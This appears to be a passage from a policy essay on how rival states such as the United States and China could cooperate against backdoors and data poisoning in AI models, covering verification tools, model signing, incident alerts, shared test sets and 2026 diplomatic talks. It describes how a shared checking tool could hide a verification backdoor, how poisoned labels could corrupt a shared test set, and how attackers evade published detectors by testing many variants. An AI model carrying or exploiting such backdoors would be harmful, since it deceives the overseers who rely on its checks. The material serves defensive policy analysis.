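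The risks of planting a backdoor reduce the 4 points. The attacker's own companies may train on the poisoned data, an intruder may take over the backdoor, or a misfire may start a crisis. If the expected damage to the attacker exceeds 4 points, planting backdoors is a mistake even for a state that has little to fear from its rival's backdoors. A government that estimates this damage correctly would then refrain without an agreement. An intelligence agency may underestimate it, because the agency gets the credit for a successful operation while companies and other ministries bear most of the damage from a failed one.

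## What rival states could agree on

Rival states cannot rely on each other's promises not to plant backdoors, because they would have little chance of detecting a violation. The easiest agreements to reach are therefore those that make each state safer even if the other breaks its promise.

### Sharing the nuclear lock

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) say this was possible because both governments wanted to avoid accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. When China asked for similar help in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it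 feared revealing too much about American weapons.

The Soviet Union didn't have to promise anything in return, and the United States didn't have to check whether the Soviets used the designs. Advice on protecting stored weights or keeping training records could be shared the same way. A Chinese developer that follows it is less likely to release a model that a terrorist or thief has tampered with, which also benefits Americans who download the model.

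The comparison works less well for backdoor detectors. Knowing how a lock worked gave Soviet officers little help against American warheads because they couldn't get near them. An attacker who knows how a detector works can avoid it more easily, and anyone can reach a rival's models through the public web.

### The UN norm on hidden functions

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain of digital products and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". That December the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the norms. A backdoor in a language model fits that phrase well, although the experts were mainly concerned with ordinary software and equipment.

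In June 2017, Russian military intelligence spread NotPetya through a backdoor in accounting software. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid one in a software update from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. UN members still reaffirmed their norms for state behaviour in cyberspace in 2021, and an expert report that year suggested that governments use national rules to prohibit hidden functions.

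The norm has survived, but at least one of the governments that negotiated it has ignored it. It has no inspectors and no penalty for violations. It may have prevented some operations, but nobody could know, because governments don't announce the operations they decide against.

### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks a state takes when it works with a rival on the technical side of AI safety: the work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They assess these risks for work on verification (checking claims about an AI system), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

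| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if the check covers only agreed claims | Possible, such as details of chips or data-centre security | A backdoor in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal if both already know the material | Avoidable by choice of topic | No direct chance, though states may bend standards to their advantage |
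| Infrastructure | Possible through reuse | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible through techniques that get more out of a model | Likely for subjects such as cyberattack | Access to the models and systems under test |

Verification and protocols are the easier areas in Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, mainly because they can be limited to things both sides already know. A check might confirm that a particular model was trained on a particular data set, whereas an evaluation tries to find out something new about the model. Joint testing may also require access to the model itself, the same access someone needs to plant a backdoor by editing its weights. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid infrastructure and evaluations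 altogether, since some joint work, such as writing a benchmark, carries little risk.

The Open Skies Treaty is an example of a check with agreed limits. It let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. A comparable check on AI might run an agreed scanner inside the developer's data centre and report only whether a model passed. Countries can withdraw from such arrangements, as the treaty's two most important members did when the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

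The NSA put a backdoor in Dual_EC, a published standard. Bucknall and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that drawing up protocols gives a rival no way to do direct harm because nobody touches an AI system in the process. A written procedure for storing records is safe enough, but a standard that includes cryptographic constants, reference code or a trained model needs the same scrutiny as a tool.

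### A backdoor in the checking tool

A rival that helps build a verification tool could hide what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor" in it and use it to fake compliance. Suppose two rival countries write a program that checks whether a developer's training log is complete. If one country's engineers secretly make the program pass any log with a certain hidden mark, that country can leave anything out of its logs. The other country would be worse off than without the program, because it would trust the false result.

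Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. That should work fairly well for a short program that many people can read, but it would work badly for a tool that contained a neural network. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testers who can only send queries may be unable to find one either. A joint tool would be easier to trust if it contained no trained parts.

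Verification often needs random numbers too, for instance to choose which stretches of a training run to repeat. If one side picks them, the other will suspect a trick, as people did with the NSA's elliptic-curve seeds. A standard cryptographic procedure avoids this. Each side chooses a long secret number, $a$ or $b$, and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the sides reveal their numbers and compute

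$$s = H(a \,\|\, b)$$

which is the hash of the two numbers joined together. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new one wouldn't match the published hash. So neither can steer $s$, and each knows this without trusting the other. (The side that reveals last could refuse if it disliked the result, but the refusal would be obvious.)

### What the two countries' own documents have in common

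Talks might start with concerns the two countries already share. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found that the reliability of AI systems is one such concern. On security, they cite earlier work by Giardini and Fritz, who found meaningful alignment between the two countries' cybersecurity requirements for AI. Giardini and Fritz also found that enforcement differs, with China licensing some systems in advance and the United States relying more on prohibitions.

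These ratings are careful judgements rather than measurements. Two of the researchers rated each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones.

States can share an interest in reliable AI without sharing a position on backdoors. Engineers usually judge reliability by how often a system fails in normal use, and a backdoored model can do very well on that measure. Officials who agree that AI should be reliable could therefore agree on tests that would miss every well-made backdoor. The shared interest is still useful, because a government that already requires developers to test for accidental failures has people and procedures it could also use to test for planted ones.

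### Five possible measures

Several measures would address backdoors more directly. They differ in how much a state has to reveal and in whether it could catch a rival that cheated.

| Measure | What the rival learns | Whether cheating would show | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test sets of backdoored models | The attack methods a contributor includes | False labels, often; withheld methods, no | Buyers and researchers who can't make their own |
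| Common signing standards | Public keys and who holds them | Altered files, yes; backdoors planted before signing, no | People who download the other country's models |
| Incident notices | That a system was compromised, and perhaps how its owner found out | Only if the incident comes out some other way | Whoever else uses the same model or data |
| Open-source detectors | What the detectors miss | Hidden exceptions in readable code, often | Defenders with little expertise of their own |
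| A pledge not to plant backdoors | Almost nothing | Seldom | The country that depends more on AI |

Rival states could agree to build shared test sets of backdoored and clean models. TrojAI has already published thousands of backdoored models, so further sets need not reveal much. If two rivals contributed, each would test detectors on backdoors that the detectors' designers hadn't seen. They could also share the cost of the many clean models needed to measure a low false-alarm rate.

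A dishonest contributor could poison the shared set by submitting a backdoored model labelled as clean. Detectors trained on the set would learn to ignore that kind of backdoor. The organisers could reduce this danger by accepting only models that come with their training data and code, and by retraining a random sample. They can't stop a state from keeping its best methods to itself, so a detector that does well on the shared set may still miss that state's backdoors.

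**Signing** models is the least risky of the five measures. A common signature format would let a programmer in Ohio confirm that a copy of Qwen is the one Alibaba released, without trusting the Chinese government or the site that hosts the copy. Americans would probably benefit more at first, because they can download Chinese open-weight models freely. Chinese companies could show that a malicious copy isn't theirs.

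The countries would have to agree on which cryptography to use. China has its own signature standard, SM2, and NIST's curves have drawn suspicion in the past. The countries could avoid choosing between them by putting two signatures on each file, one from each country's preferred system, and rejecting the file if either fails. An attacker would then have to break both systems. American companies might also worry that working with Chinese ones would break export rules, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions for work on standards.

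Rival states could agree to warn each other about backdoored models and poisoned web text. A warning about a model need only include the file's hash, which lets the other country check whether anyone there has a copy without revealing how the sender found the backdoor. A warning about poisoned text is more awkward because it would need to list the pages. If the rival planted the text, its intelligence service would learn from the notice that the operation had failed, so the victim may prefer to say nothing and keep watching.

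Either country could also stay quiet about an incident that embarrassed it, or send a false warning to make the other withdraw a good model. A false warning would be fairly easy to expose if it had to include evidence that the recipient could test, but silence is harder to deal with. The two sides would also need a common definition of an AI incident, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and would have to agree on how serious an event must be to count and who receives the details. A definition based on harm would leave out a dormant backdoor because it hasn't caused any yet, although a warning would do the most good at that stage.

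Governments could pledge not to plant backdoors in civilian AI or in AI connected with nuclear weapons. In a related precedent, the leaders of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even a ruthless rival has a reason to leave nuclear warning systems alone, because a faulty one could lead a government to believe it was under attack.

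The word "civilian" would be hard to apply, because the same coding agent may work for both a hospital and a weapons maker, and a backdoor can be made to react only to the weapons maker. A pledge to rule out certain routes, such as poisoning public web text, open-weight models and shared code libraries, would be clearer, because anything planted there reaches civilians whatever its target. The two governments could present this as an interpretation of the 2015 norm instead of negotiating a new treaty. The pledge would still allow the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve, as long as the saboteurs got into the rival's project directly.

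The main weakness of a pledge is that it would be hard to enforce. Consider the earlier example in which a state gains 4 points by planting backdoors and loses 10 if its rival does the same. Suppose both have promised restraint, but one cheats, and the other retaliates if it finds out. With a probability $p$ of being found out, the cheat can expect

$$4(1-p) - 6p = 4 - 10p$$

which is more than the 0 it would get by keeping its word unless $p$ is above 40%. The victim has to find the backdoor and also show who planted it. If it has a 50% chance of each, $p$ is only 25%, and cheating gains 1.5 points on average. A pledge alone would therefore restrain only a government that already sees backdoors as dangerous to itself. Better detectors and training records would make it worth more by raising $p$.

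### Whether sharing detectors teaches attackers

The fifth measure, open-source detectors, meets an obvious objection: an attacker who has the detector can test a backdoor against it before using it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors, and the attacker makes variants that each have an independent 10% chance of passing. With 22 variants, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$$

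A detector that does very well in a published test could be nearly useless against a patient state. In experiments that support this concern, both the GRASP attack and the backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues trained against their own method got past the searches they were designed to evade. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluations in general, because a way to measure a dangerous capability can guide someone trying to build it.

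The usual principle in cryptography, that good security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret, doesn't transfer very well to backdoor detection. An encryption method can be public because its users keep a secret key. Most backdoor detectors have no key, so an attacker needs to know only the method to evade them.

Much of what a government might share about detecting backdoors is already public, including Neural Cleanse and Microsoft's account of its scanner, and Chinese researchers can build their own versions. Keeping a detector secret mostly hides it from people who could have used it for defence. Evading detection can also make a backdoor less dependable. Haselhorst and colleagues' evasive backdoor worked less reliably and sometimes went off by accident. A weaker attacker, such as a criminal who copies someone else's method, may be unable to evade the detector at all.

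Some defences work just as well after they become public. Voting among separately trained models tolerates just as many poisoned examples when the attacker knows how the vote works, and masking a question with a random number works as long as the attacker can't predict the number. Rivals could share these defences freely, although so far they either work only for fairly simple tasks or greatly reduce accuracy.

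Companies should keep their data filters secret, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. For scanners that inspect finished models, a reasonable compromise is to publish one and keep another private. If the private scanner catches half of the backdoors that get past the public one, an attacker who has tested every variant against the public scanner still has a 50% chance of being discovered. The benefit is smaller if both scanners rely on the same signs.

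### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round. In it, former American officials argue that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn about American ones in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but also to say little.

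On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). He had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The proposal left out export controls on chips, one of the two countries' main disputes, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

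Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House later that week. A White House fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could help if a backdoor in a weapon activated by accident.

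Trade officials have run much of the US-China talks on AI. China's Commerce Ministry described the September discussion as the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). These officials can discuss standards and testing, but a promise not to plant backdoors would have to bind the intelligence services, which don't answer to them.

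In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

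Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments' accounts differ. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

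A rule that humans must be involved in decisions gives limited protection against backdoors. An officer who approves a strike on the advice of a backdoored model satisfies the rule but is relying on false information.

None of these public statements mentions backdoors, poisoned training data or the integrity of models, though officials may have discussed them in private. Xi's phrase "security risks" is broad enough to cover all three, and two items already on the agenda could include them without a new negotiation. Exchanges on testing before release could cover tests for backdoors. The two sides could also use the incident channel to warn each other about compromised models, if they agree that a dormant backdoor counts as an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
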